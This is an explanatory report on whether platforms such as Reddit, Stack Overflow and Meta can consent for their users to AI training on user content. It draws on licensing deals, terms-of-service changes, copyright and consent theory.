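# Whether platforms can consent for their users to AI training on user content

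## How user content comes to train AI models, and what consent means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. People wrote much of that text for each other, in answers on programming forums, arguments on Reddit and captions on Instagram. Such text is a form of user content, which also includes images, votes and other material that people put on websites they do not own. Platforms, the organisations that host this material under their own terms, sell AI developers access to it or train models on it themselves, relying on terms that users accepted when they joined. The question is whether this permission can substitute for the users' own consent.

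In 2012, a programmer might have answered a stranger's question on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers, and then forgotten about it. On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By its own count, the site held more than 59 million questions and answers posted over 15 years, which would include the 2012 answer unless someone had deleted it. OpenAI would use this content and feedback from the community to improve its models. The programmer had no part in the arrangement, which SiliconANGLE's *Stack Overflow to provide coding knowledge for OpenAI models* (2024) described as a "content licensing partnership".

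The deal covers both retrieval and training. In retrieval, ChatGPT can fetch a Stack Overflow post while answering a question and credit the community for it. The post remains a separate document, which the site can take down. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. EU disclosure rules make the same distinction. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must describe the material used to train a model, but not material the model only retrieves.

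### Three routes from a post to a model

The most direct route is for a platform to train its own AI on its users' content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists publicly shared posts from both among the sources for its AI, together with people's interactions with its AI features. In Europe, Fortune (2025) reported, Meta planned to train on public posts and comments from 27 May 2025 unless the user opted out. Training was therefore the default for users who did nothing, whereas an opt-in rule would have required Meta to get their agreement first. Meta develops its own AI models, including Muse Spark, which it put on the EU market in April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). This route therefore needs no contract with an outside buyer, and the only agreement is between Meta and the user.

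Stack Overflow made a data licensing deal, an agreement that gives a developer access to a platform's user content, usually for money. The user gives the platform a licence, which is permission to use the work, and the platform passes some of that permission on to the developer as a sublicence. The user takes part only in the first step. The European rules do not fully account for this. The European Commission asks for little detail about licensed data on the ground that the rightsholders "are parties to the licensing agreements". A newspaper that licenses its own articles is a party, but the programmer who wrote a Stack Overflow answer in 2012 is not, and may well still own the copyright in it.

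A developer can also copy publicly available content without a deal, using a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. Developers run their own crawlers and also draw on public collections such as Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, commercially licensed datasets, pages that the company's crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, and chats from users who allowed their use. A website can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but the file is not legally binding, as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?*. Anthropic respects it "where appropriate". The site's operator writes the file, so even when nobody asks permission, the standard way to object is available to the platform rather than to the person who wrote the post.

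A post can reach a model by more than one route, and its author usually cannot find out which it took. The 2012 answer might have reached a model through a public crawl years before the 2024 deal. EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these should show rightsholders the top 10% of the web domains that a developer scraped. But when the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, looked at the summaries as enforcement began in August 2026, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, as its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports. Anthropic's summary, for instance, lists only kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics. At the start of December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 published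 summaries, and 46 models that in the group's preliminary view needed one but had none.

### What training does with a post

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct one slightly more likely. Anthropic says the text used to train Claude Opus 5 came to more than ten trillion tokens. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what tone it takes, using smaller sets of examples and preference data, which are records of which answers people liked better. User content can be used at both stages. The text of the 2012 answer can go into pretraining, and the votes it collected already record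 people's preferences, so a forum that licenses its archive may be passing on its users' judgements along with their text.

All those nudges change the same parameters, so nobody can simply remove the 2012 answer afterwards. There is no file to delete, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text. Pistilli and Trevelin note that a person can give consent in a moment but cannot withdraw it in the same way unless the developer retrains the whole model. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) calls an opt-out after training "pointless and ineffective". That seems to go a little far, because a developer that drops the post from its dataset can keep it out of the next model, provided it trains that model from scratch and has no second copy from somewhere else. But the point holds for the model that already exists. European deletion rights do not solve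 this problem either, according to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, because a deletion request covers the data that a person gave the company while using its product and leaves the trained model unchanged. Refusing before training is therefore far more effective than refusing afterwards.

### Consent as a power to permit

Consent changes what another person may do without wronging you. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, shows this with cases like a colleague's mug, which is off limits until the colleague says you may borrow it. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, says more exactly that valid consent cancels a directed duty, meaning a duty that one person owes to another in particular. When consent was necessary and missing, the person entitled to give it has been wronged and has a special standing to complain,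 which bystanders who disapprove do not have.

Consent therefore releases someone only from duties owed to the person who gives it. In one of Healey's examples, a woman lets a man eat her salad, but he has promised a third person that he won't. Because she consents, he doesn't wrong her by eating it, but he still breaks his promise. Similarly, the programmer's consent would release OpenAI from whatever it owes the programmer, but not from anything it owes a colleague whose code the programmer had pasted into the answer.

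All of this assumes that training on the answer without asking would wrong the programmer, which is disputable. The programmer posted the answer so that strangers could learn from it, and no human reader needed further permission to do so. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* offers two grounds for a claim against developers. Under the labour theory, people who make something ought to be paid when others take it for their own products. Under the personality theory, a piece of expression is partly an extension of the person who made it. The note concedes that the labour theory fits ideas awkwardly, since the author still has the post after it is copied. The personality argument looks stronger for a poem or a family photograph than for a fix to a sorting function. The strength of the claim therefore probably varies from post to post, which makes it hard to set one rule for all 59 million.

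### The conditions of valid consent

Most careful thinking about when consent is valid comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists the core requirements as being informed, voluntary and given by a competent person. "Informed" covers both what the other side disclosed and what the person understood, and people don't always understand what is disclosed to them. Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person didn't take it. Others require actual understanding, and the difference matters for terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

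Voluntary consent must be free of coercion, which is roughly a threat to make someone worse off unless they agree. *Consent* (Simmons, 1998) also rules out exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Cases where someone merely lacks good alternatives are harder to judge. A patient who must choose between an unpleasant drug and death can still, it seems, agree to the drug. Competence is the capacity to make the decision. Platforms have young users, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) notes that in California a parent or guardian must consent to data collection for a child under 13.

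Consent should also be specific. People consent to an act under some description, and medical ethicists usually object when a patient agrees to whatever the doctor thinks best. But they allow some broad consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US federal rules have since 2018 let people who give blood in one trial authorise its use in any future trial. A defender of broad platform terms could cite this rule, but a critic would reply that blood donors at least know any later use will be in a medical trial.

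Finally, the person must be able to withdraw. Participants in medical research may leave at any point, but users have no real equivalent once a model has been trained on their content.

Silence can express consent, as when a patient holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe, but only where a shared convention gives the silence that meaning. Opt-out schemes depend on such a convention because they treat silence as consent.

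The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes much of the medical list a legal requirement. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Kyi and colleagues argue that consent notices still work badly for later reuse of data, such as training generative AI, the leading example, because they deal with data at the moment of collection.

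In medicine, how strictly these conditions apply depends on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale, on which consent must meet a stricter standard when the risk is higher, the values at stake are more contested, or the person asking has a greater conflict of interest and less supervision. A routine blood draw, for example, needs no form. For studies of anonymised health records, the entry suggests that individual consent may even protect patients poorly, because few can assess the security risk, and that technical safeguards and democratic decisions may serve them better. For a forum post such as a single programming answer, the risk is low, but a platform that sells its users' work has a very strong conflict of interest, which calls for a stricter standard.

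### Consent, licence, law and legitimacy

A licence differs from consent, even when one click is supposed to provide both. A licence gives legal permission, and under property law its validity seldom depends on how much the owner understood. It can last forever, pass to strangers and survive a change of mind, all of which fit poorly with consent on the medical model. So the programmer may have granted a valid licence in 2012 without consenting to AI training, while another user might be delighted to help train a model but never have granted a licence broad enough to allow it.

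Legality is separate from consent, because the law often permits a use that nobody consented to. Under European data protection law, as Pistilli and Trevelin explain, consent is only one of several grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. EU copyright law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form. India's data protection act is stricter in one respect, because it has a closed list of uses that need no consent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that wants to train on customer data it collected without consent for training must get fresh consent, anonymise the data or leave it out. The same training run can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, although the moral relation between the developer and the person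 who wrote the text is the same in both.

In a licensing deal, the platform gives intermediary consent, which is permission in place of the people whose content the developer will use. The word "consent" fits somewhat awkwardly here. *The Scope of Consent* distinguishes a person's own consent from the "building consent" that an official gives for a new house. The official's power comes with the role and is limited by planning criteria. A platform that consents for its users is more like the official than like a person giving their own consent, so it is fair to ask who gave the platform that role and what criteria limit it.

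Whether platforms can consent for their users is a question about legitimacy. Here, a deal is legitimate if the people it affects have no justified complaint about who decided and how. The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about belief, so that a regime is legitimate when its subjects have faith in it (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). This report takes the normative view instead, on which users can accept a deal that wrongs them or object to one that doesn't. Protests and surveys are therefore evidence that users have complaints, but they don't settle whether those complaints are justified.

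Good results do not answer such a complaint either. *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that even when someone uses governing power for the right ends and by proper procedures, people can still ask whether that person had a right to it. The programmer may use ChatGPT every day, find it better for having learned from Stack Overflow, and still object that nobody asked permission. But power can be legitimate without every individual's consent. John Locke based political authority on each person's own consent, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau based it on laws with a democratic justification. Someone who loses a fair vote may dislike the outcome but have no complaint about who decided it.

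Anyone judging a deal like the one of May 2024 can take the questions in the following order. An early answer sometimes makes a later question unnecessary. For example, if the platform never held a licence it could pass on, the deal fails and there is no need to ask whether the users consented.

1. What did the users hand over, and which permission does the platform rely on?
2. If the platform changed its terms after people had posted, do the new terms reach the old posts?
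3. Was accepting the terms an act of consent, informed and voluntary enough to count?
4. If it was not, may the platform decide on its users' behalf anyway?
5. What have users said and done about such deals?
6. Could the platform have asked each user?
7. Could the users have decided together?
8. How does each way of deciding change whose values the model learns?

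## What the deals hand over, and under which permission

Suppose a parent wrote a long comment on Reddit in 2016 about getting a baby to sleep, and Google later trained a model on it. Google had the parent's permission only if the parent held the rights in the comment and gave Reddit a licence that covered training and let Reddit pass that permission on. Reddit must also have passed it on in its contract with Google. If any of these conditions was not met, Google would need another legal basis, such as an exception in copyright law.

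The parent probably did hold the rights. *PETLP* (Vrakas et al., 2025), a guide for researchers who work with social media data, explains that EU law sets a low bar for originality. Even an eleven-word extract can qualify for copyright if it bears its author's personal stamp. But if the parent had pasted in a page from a parenting manual, they could not have licensed that page, so Reddit couldn't have either.

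A copyright licence also does not settle data protection questions. Oh and colleagues point out that social media posts are personal data under the GDPR even when anyone can read them. A developer subject to the GDPR therefore needs a legal ground for processing the comment in addition to the licence.

### What Google and OpenAI get from Reddit

Reddit announced its deal with Google on 22 February 2024. Reuters' *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* put the price at about $60 million a year, citing one person familiar with the contract. *Reddit has struck a $60m deal with Google* (Hamilton, 2024) reports that the deal lets Google use posts to train its models and improve products such as Google Search, and gives Reddit access to Google's AI models for its own site search. In public, Google talked mostly about displaying Reddit posts and played down the training.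 In the prospectus for its stock market listing that year, Reddit valued the data licensing contracts it had signed in January 2024 at $203 million in total, over two to three years.

OpenAI made its own deal with Reddit in May 2024 for an undisclosed price. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes the Google and OpenAI deals as worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both buyers get posts through Reddit's Data API, which lets software request content in an orderly form. Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider* says Google and OpenAI each described this access as real-time and structured. A crawler could collect the parent's comment too, but it would have to keep revisiting the page to detect changes to the comment.

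The reported terms include no payment to the parent, but they do include a promise about deletion. *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes Reddit's published policy, which requires partners to respect users' decisions to delete their content. An unnamed person told Hamilton that Google's contract contains this duty. The blog raises the question of how the duty could work for models that have already trained on the posts. Nobody can simply remove one comment from a trained model, so in practice the duty can cover only stored copies, search results and the training sets of future models. Google owes the duty to Reddit, so if Google ignored it, Reddit could sue for breach of contract, but the parent, who never signed the contract, probably could not.

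### The licence that users give Reddit

Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts, quotes Reddit's user agreement that took effect on 1 July 2026. Users let Reddit use, copy, adapt and distribute what they post, under a licence that is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". The licence never expires, the parent cannot withdraw it, and Reddit owes nothing for it. The term most important to Google is "sublicensable", which lets Reddit pass its permission on. "Non-exclusive" means the parent can still license the same comment to anyone else.

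The agreement then says that the licence includes, for example, "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". Reddit presents training as something the licence already covers. Earlier versions of the licence were also broad. The Stack quoted the same adjectives when news of the Google deal emerged in 2024, and The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*, published more than ten years ago, quotes a version that was already perpetual and irrevocable and allowed commercial use.

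Reddit wrote that sentence after 2016, so whether it can govern a comment from that year is a question about changes to terms. Without it, a court would have to decide whether words like "use" and "copy" cover training. Taken literally, they do, since a developer has to copy the comment to train on it. A court might read them more narrowly if it asked what a parent in 2016 could have expected.

Reddit has set a different rule for outside developers. Under its 2023 Data API Terms, users own their content, and developers get no right to train a model on it without the "express permission of rightsholders". The parent holds the rights to the sleep comment. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also forbids anyone to train AI models on Reddit data without express written approval, even for non-commercial purposes.

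A lawyer could reconcile these documents with the Google deal. Reddit holds a licence that covers training, withholds that permission from ordinary developers and sells it to Google. Ordinary developers must therefore get permission from the author. But this result is odd if the parent's consent is what matters. A student who wants to train a small model on the sleep comment must ask the parent, while Google need not, simply because it has a contract with Reddit. The parent has done nothing to favour Google over the student.

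### Reddit reconsiders its own permission

Reddit's contract with Google has a limited term, although the parent's licence to Reddit is perpetual. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (September 2025) reported early talks about a second deal. Reddit wanted deeper integration with Google's AI products, in a way that would encourage people to start contributing to its forums.

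By July 2026, Reddit was considering whether to renew at all. IT之家's *AI侵蚀流量* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of 21 July, explains that people were using AI search instead of browsing Reddit's forums as the $60 million-a-year contract neared its end. On 30 July, an analyst asked Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, whether the company might stop licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. According to Reddit's transcript of the call (2026), Huffman answered that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that other buyers were interested.

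Reddit reported its results without announcing a new deal, and its shares fell 21% the next day, The Straits Times reported. Huffman had played down such deals two years earlier, saying in Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) that "This doesn't make or break Reddit." By share of revenue, that was still true in 2026, but investors were counting on growth. The pressure continued after the next results, when ykevinzhang (2026) urged Reddit in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* to monetise its data "more aggressively".

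On the July call, Huffman also said AI companies use Reddit's content for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", for grounding (retrieval), and as a search index. He called the choices about training, search links and AI summaries "all independent decisions". Reddit can therefore sell one use, refuse another, and reconsider when a contract ends.

The parent has no such choice, having accepted every use at once and permanently. If Reddit can reasonably want to decide again when AI companies find a new use for its archive, so can its users. Consulting an enormous number of authors would be much harder than negotiating a handful of contracts, but that difficulty doesn't show that the authors made the decision.

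### Creative Commons at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's deals appear similar to Reddit's. Google signed in February 2024, three months before OpenAI. Both get the content through a paid interface called OverflowAPI, and the companies published no prices. Google planned to bring Stack Overflow's answers into its Gemini assistant for programmers, and Stack Overflow uses AI models from both companies in its own products. A programmer who answered a question in 2012 gets no money but may get credit when ChatGPT retrieves the answer.

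Stack Overflow's users, however, publish under a Creative Commons licence, one of a set of standard licences that authors use to let the public reuse their work. Stack Overflow uses the version called BY-SA, for "attribution" and "share-alike". Anyone may copy and adapt the 2012 answer, even for profit, if they credit the programmer. Anyone who publishes an adapted version must also release it under the same terms. The programmer therefore gave this permission directly to everyone, including OpenAI, which did not need Stack Overflow to pass it on.

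The licence lets a developer copy the answer into a private training set, because its conditions apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation of it. It is less clear whether they apply when the developer publishes the trained model. If the model counts as an adaptation of the answer, the developer would have to release the model under BY-SA too. Most developers would deny that it is an adaptation, since the answer had only a tiny influence on the model's parameters. That argument is weaker if the model can reproduce the answer.

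The same distinction applies to what a chatbot writes. If it repeats the programmer's sorting function nearly word for word, the chatbot's developer is sharing the answer and should credit the programmer. If it explains the method in new words, the developer owes nothing under the licence, because copyright doesn't protect methods or ideas. But a trained model usually has no record of what it learned from each answer, so OpenAI can seldom credit the posts ChatGPT only learned from. It can credit the posts ChatGPT retrieves fairly easily. The Creative Commons conditions don't apply to training where copyright law allows it without permission.

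Stack Overflow's current terms also give the company a separate licence to use and commercially exploit what users post. If OpenAI relies on the Creative Commons licence, it must meet that licence's conditions. If it relies on the separate licence, it may have to meet only the terms it agreed with Stack Overflow, provided that licence covers an answer from 2012 and lets the company pass it on. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which permission OpenAI relies on. Neither licence ends when a user deletes an answer, as some tried to do after the OpenAI deal.

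A Creative Commons licence comes closer than Reddit's licence to being the users' own consent. A programmer who posts on Stack Overflow under Creative Commons lets anyone use the work, even commercially, and so has a weak complaint when a stranger makes money from it. But the licence has conditions, and the programmer never agreed to let an AI developer share the work without meeting them, even if the developer has a deal with Stack Overflow.

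### What a non-exclusive licence leaves out

Because Reddit's licence is non-exclusive, Reddit can let Google use its users' content but has much less power to stop anyone else from using it. Under US copyright law, only the owner of a right, or someone with an exclusive licence to it, can sue for infringement. If a company copies the sleep comment without permission, that claim belongs to the parent.

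Platforms have tried to get around this with other legal claims. X Corp., which runs X (formerly Twitter), sued Bright Data, which collects and sells data from public web pages. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, as Reddit's users do, so X relied mainly on breach of contract and similar claims under state law.

Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. He reasoned that if X could use state law to stop people copying posts, or to charge them for it, X would in effect have a private copyright over work that belonged to its users. That would conflict with federal copyright law, which leaves such decisions to the copyright owner and allows some uses without anyone's permission. Alsup also objected that X wanted both a host's legal protection from responsibility for users' posts and an owner's power to exclude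 others. Other courts need not follow the ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

On this reasoning, X's permission was never the one Bright Data needed. The same would be true of Reddit's permission, which helps explain what Google pays Reddit for. Google gets convenient delivery and a sublicence that should protect it if authors sue. The sublicence is worth a lot if training requires permission. But if US courts treat a particular kind of training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, Google is paying mostly for delivery.

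European law may give a platform something of its own to sell. Oh and colleagues describe a database right, separate from copyright, which can protect a collection when someone has invested substantially in assembling or presenting it. Reddit might hold that right in its archive as a whole while the parent keeps the copyright in the comment, so a developer could need permission from both.

A platform can also make copying harder in practice. In late October 2026, Reddit announced a move towards showing its content mainly to logged-in users. Its homepage will remain open to everyone, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) lists keeping AI companies from scraping and improving ad targeting among the reasons for the test.

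Requiring logins may also help Reddit legally. In another 2024 case, a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Users must accept the terms before they can log in, although a court following Alsup's reasoning could still reject a contract claim about copying. Reddit has also sued AI companies over scraping. None of this amounts to the parent refusing permission, and the login requirement may keep the comment from some of the tired strangers the parent wrote it for.

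### Thirty-three cents

Dividing Reddit's data income by its number of users gives a rough idea of what is at stake for each user. Reddit reports that income under "other revenue", which PPC Land (2026) calls "the line that carries data licensing". Reddit told investors that other revenue was $43 million in the second quarter of 2026, and EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* puts its daily users at 130.3 million. That is about 33 cents per daily user for the quarter, compared with $5.85 from advertising.

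The next quarter's figure was slightly higher, at about 37 cents per daily user. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports other revenue of $48 million and the same number of daily users. Both figures slightly overstate licensing income per user, because other revenue also includes sources such as Reddit's paid subscription.

But Reddit's daily users are a different group from the people whose work it licenses. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of them were logged out in the second quarter. People need an account to post, so these visitors were only reading at the time, and many of those who had logged in were probably only reading too. The archive also goes back about 20 years. If the parent left Reddit in 2017, no user count for 2026 includes them, but their comment may still be there.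 A stranger who finds it through a search engine counts as a daily user without posting anything.

The answer therefore changes a great deal with the number one divides by:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Number | Share of $43 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weekly users | 514.6 million | 8 cents |
| Daily users | 130.3 million | 33 cents |
| Daily users who were logged in | 52.6 million | 82 cents |
| Posts and comments in the archive | 26 billion | 0.17 cents |

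Reddit's count of posts and comments is the closest of these to what the company licenses. On that basis, a parent who had written a thousand comments would account for about $1.65 a quarter. Even this estimate is crude, since a detailed comment about infant sleep is presumably worth more to a developer than a one-word joke, and Reddit may not license everything in the archive. Still, the amounts are so small that most users' strongest complaint is probably that Reddit made the decision without them, rather than that they lost income.

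## When the terms change after people have posted

The parent who wrote about infant sleep in 2016 accepted Reddit's user agreement before Reddit added the sentence about AI training. If the parent still uses the site, Reddit can argue that they accepted the new agreement by staying, and that it covers their earlier posts. If they left in 2017, they never accepted the new sentence, and Reddit must rely on the older, vaguer wording. Two comments in the same thread can therefore be under different permissions.

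Companies revise their terms constantly, usually for routine reasons. Anyone judging a change should start with what the new terms allow, which may be much more than the company says it plans to do. In Axios' *Terms-of-service land grab*, the lawyer Mauricio Uribe warned that "reassurances can change on the fly". A company that takes a broad permission and promises on its blog not to use it can later drop the promise without asking anyone.

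It also matters whether the new terms apply to old posts. Users who hear of a change can stop posting photos, but they posted their older ones under different terms. They can delete those only if the notice arrives in time and describes the change plainly, which a link to a long revised document hardly does. Unless users can turn training off and keep their accounts, they can only accept or reject the whole service. Because developers can't readily remove a post from a trained model, a company that drops the change before training does far less harm than one that apologises afterwards.

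### Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer

In August 2023, customers of the video-calling company Zoom noticed that its revised terms gave it a permanent licence to use their content for purposes that included training AI. The alarm is easy to understand, because therapists and lawyers hold confidential conversations on Zoom. Zoom first promised not to train on audio, video or chats without consent, meaning that of the customer who ran the account, so an employer could have consented for its staff. Other people on the call would see a notice and could leave. Within days Zoom wrote into its terms that it would not train any AI models on customers' calls, chats or shared files. Its chief executive apologised. More than three-quarters of the 1,074 American adults in a survey cited by Axios said they trusted Zoom less, though that figure doesn't measure how many stopped using it.

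Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, got into similar trouble in June 2024 over a phrase about automation. Many customers thought it referred to AI training, according to Tan, in *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*. They had to accept the new terms to keep using software they were already paying for, and at least one, the YouTuber Sasha Yanshin, cancelled his subscription. Adobe replied that customers had misunderstood and that it had never trained generative AI on their content, then added explanations to the terms. Adobe did train its Firefly image generator on pictures that contributors had put up for sale on Adobe Stock, its marketplace, and some of those contributors objected too. If Adobe's account is right, training wronged none of the protesting customers, but the notice still failed because they couldn't tell from the wording what they were agreeing to.

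A year later WeTransfer, a service for sending large files, published terms that would have let it use those files to improve machine-learning models for content moderation. The terms were due to apply to existing users from 8 August 2025. After protests in July, the company removed the reference to machine learning and said that it didn't train AI on customers' files. The new terms would have reached little old content, since files sent through WeTransfer usually expire, and the company changed them before they took effect. The replacement licence still covered "developing" and "improving" the service, two words that caused much more trouble for Meta.

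### Meta and other people's websites

Meta's new commercial terms of autumn 2026 went further than any of these, because they covered material that nobody had put on Meta's platforms. For example, a local newspaper might post its headlines on a Facebook page and let readers comment on its own website. If it kept using the page after 30 October, it would authorise Meta to crawl that website, collect its contents and come back for updates. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping*, reports that Stephen Beale of the website The Steampunk Explorer was among the first to notice this. Meta could also create "test credentials", which might let it register its own accounts and read pages that the newspaper shows only to registered readers.

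Meta's commercial terms in force since March 2024 had no such clause. Its advertising terms of August 2025 let it crawl websites, but only those of advertisers. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) reports that the revision covered every business with a page or account, even one that had never bought an ad. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) quotes the original wording, which let Meta use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

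The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American publishers, read the clause as also covering content posted by a site's own users. On that reading, the newspaper would have given Meta permission to use its readers' comments. The terms also required publishers to indemnify Meta against lawsuits over the content, so the newspaper would have had to cover Meta's costs if a commenter sued. Some commenters might not have had a Facebook account, and would have had no reason to read Meta's terms.

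*An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (News/Media Alliance, 2026) quotes terms that required a business that objected to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Meta answered that publishers could still block its crawlers through robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. The alliance replied that the terms didn't commit Meta to obeying the file, and that a publisher who blocked Meta's advertising crawler would break its own ads. The alliance isn't neutral, since its members want to be paid for their archives, but the wording it quotes supports most of its complaint.

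Meta said the update changed nothing, applied only to advertising and business products and was "not about scraping news sites". An advertising company does have ordinary reasons to visit the pages its ads link to, such as checking them for scams, but a clause written for that purpose could have been far narrower.

By 17 October, Meta had deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted use to "advertising and business products". Meta could still have trained an ad-writing model on the newspaper's archive, because training a model is one way to develop a product. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, called the new wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". The limit was a real concession, but Meta didn't define "business products".

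Publishers quickly organised against Meta's updated commercial terms. In a letter of 22 October, the News/Media Alliance told Meta to withdraw the terms and to let publishers opt in to crawling separately from their use of Meta's business products. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* that the Movement for an Open Web asked regulators in Brussels and London to suspend the terms. According to Guaglione (2026), in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*, Meta delayed the start date to 20 November, which gave it time to explain the changes to publishers and advertisers.

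In Norway, ten media companies went to court with the support of their trade association, MBL. On 28 October the Oslo District Court issued a temporary injunction suspending the terms until a final ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). The publishers have not yet won the case. MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) stresses that the industry acted collectively, and Cole puts the number of media companies behind the case at 180.

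Meta announced a general pause the same day. The Norwegian court, the British regulator and the publishers were all putting pressure on it at the time, so it is hard to say which of them influenced the decision most.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal investigation two days later anyway. It must first establish whether Meta holds a dominant position in some UK market, and then whether its terms abuse that position. Terms can fail this test even if every business, including the newspaper, accepted them. The CMA (2026) is concerned that businesses would have no say in whether or how Meta uses material from their websites. Those uses could include building AI features.

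The investigation also covers the terms that businesses have already accepted, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). This matters to advertisers because the pause left in force advertising terms that let Meta crawl their websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). The CMA expects to gather evidence until January 2027 and has reached no finding. It also hasn't yet named the market it will examine. That choice will shape the case, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, because Meta might dominate social media, for example, without dominating display advertising.

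On 18 November, Meta said it would consult news organisations and others in three stages. It expects to show publishers and regulators a new draft in early 2027 and has given no new start date, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

### Why some companies retreated

Many companies, including Google and X, changed their terms and kept the changes. In July 2023, Google added eight words to its privacy policy so that it could use public information to train its chatbot and other services. X added a sentence about machine learning that September.

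Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer sell tools for private work to paying customers who can switch to a competitor. They also had little to lose by backing down, since none needed customers' files to build its main product. Google and X develop large AI models and have much to gain from public posts. Their users mostly pay nothing, and anyone who leaves X loses their followers.

The businesses on Facebook don't fit this explanation. A local newspaper that depends on Facebook for readers can't easily leave, yet Meta paused. The publishers had trade associations, lawyers, valuable copyrights and access to regulators. Business customers sometimes get better treatment without a fight. When Microsoft claimed a right in 2023 to use customers' data for AI training, it promised not to train its foundation models on data from business products such as Microsoft 365. But Axios notes that only some large businesses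 can negotiate, while smaller firms, like consumers, must usually click "agree" or leave. A bakery with a Facebook page probably has bargaining power closer to an ordinary user's than to a newspaper group's.

Ordinary users have won a similar pause when somebody organised on their behalf. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the campaign group noyb (the European Center for Digital Rights) filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta went ahead in May 2025, with an opt-out, so the publishers' 2026 pause may not last either.

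All of these episodes are famous because people noticed the change. Nobody knows how many similar changes went unnoticed, so we can't tell from these episodes how often protest works.

### Changed terms in American law

In the United States, a company that wants to change a contract must normally offer the new terms and get the other side to accept them. Most platforms get around this by stating in advance that anyone who keeps using the service accepts whatever changes they make. ConductAtlas' *Policy updates binding on continued use* found such clauses at 284 of the 343 platforms it tracks, or about 83%. Courts don't always enforce these clauses.

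Whether new terms bind existing users depends largely on whether the users were notified. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company had put a revised contract on its website without telling its customers. Joe Douglas, a customer, kept using the service for four years. A federal appeals court held that he hadn't accepted the changes, because nobody can accept an offer they don't know about, and customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms. In a 2016 case about face recognition, Facebook had emailed users about its new terms and shown them a notification on the site, and the judge treated their continued use as acceptance.

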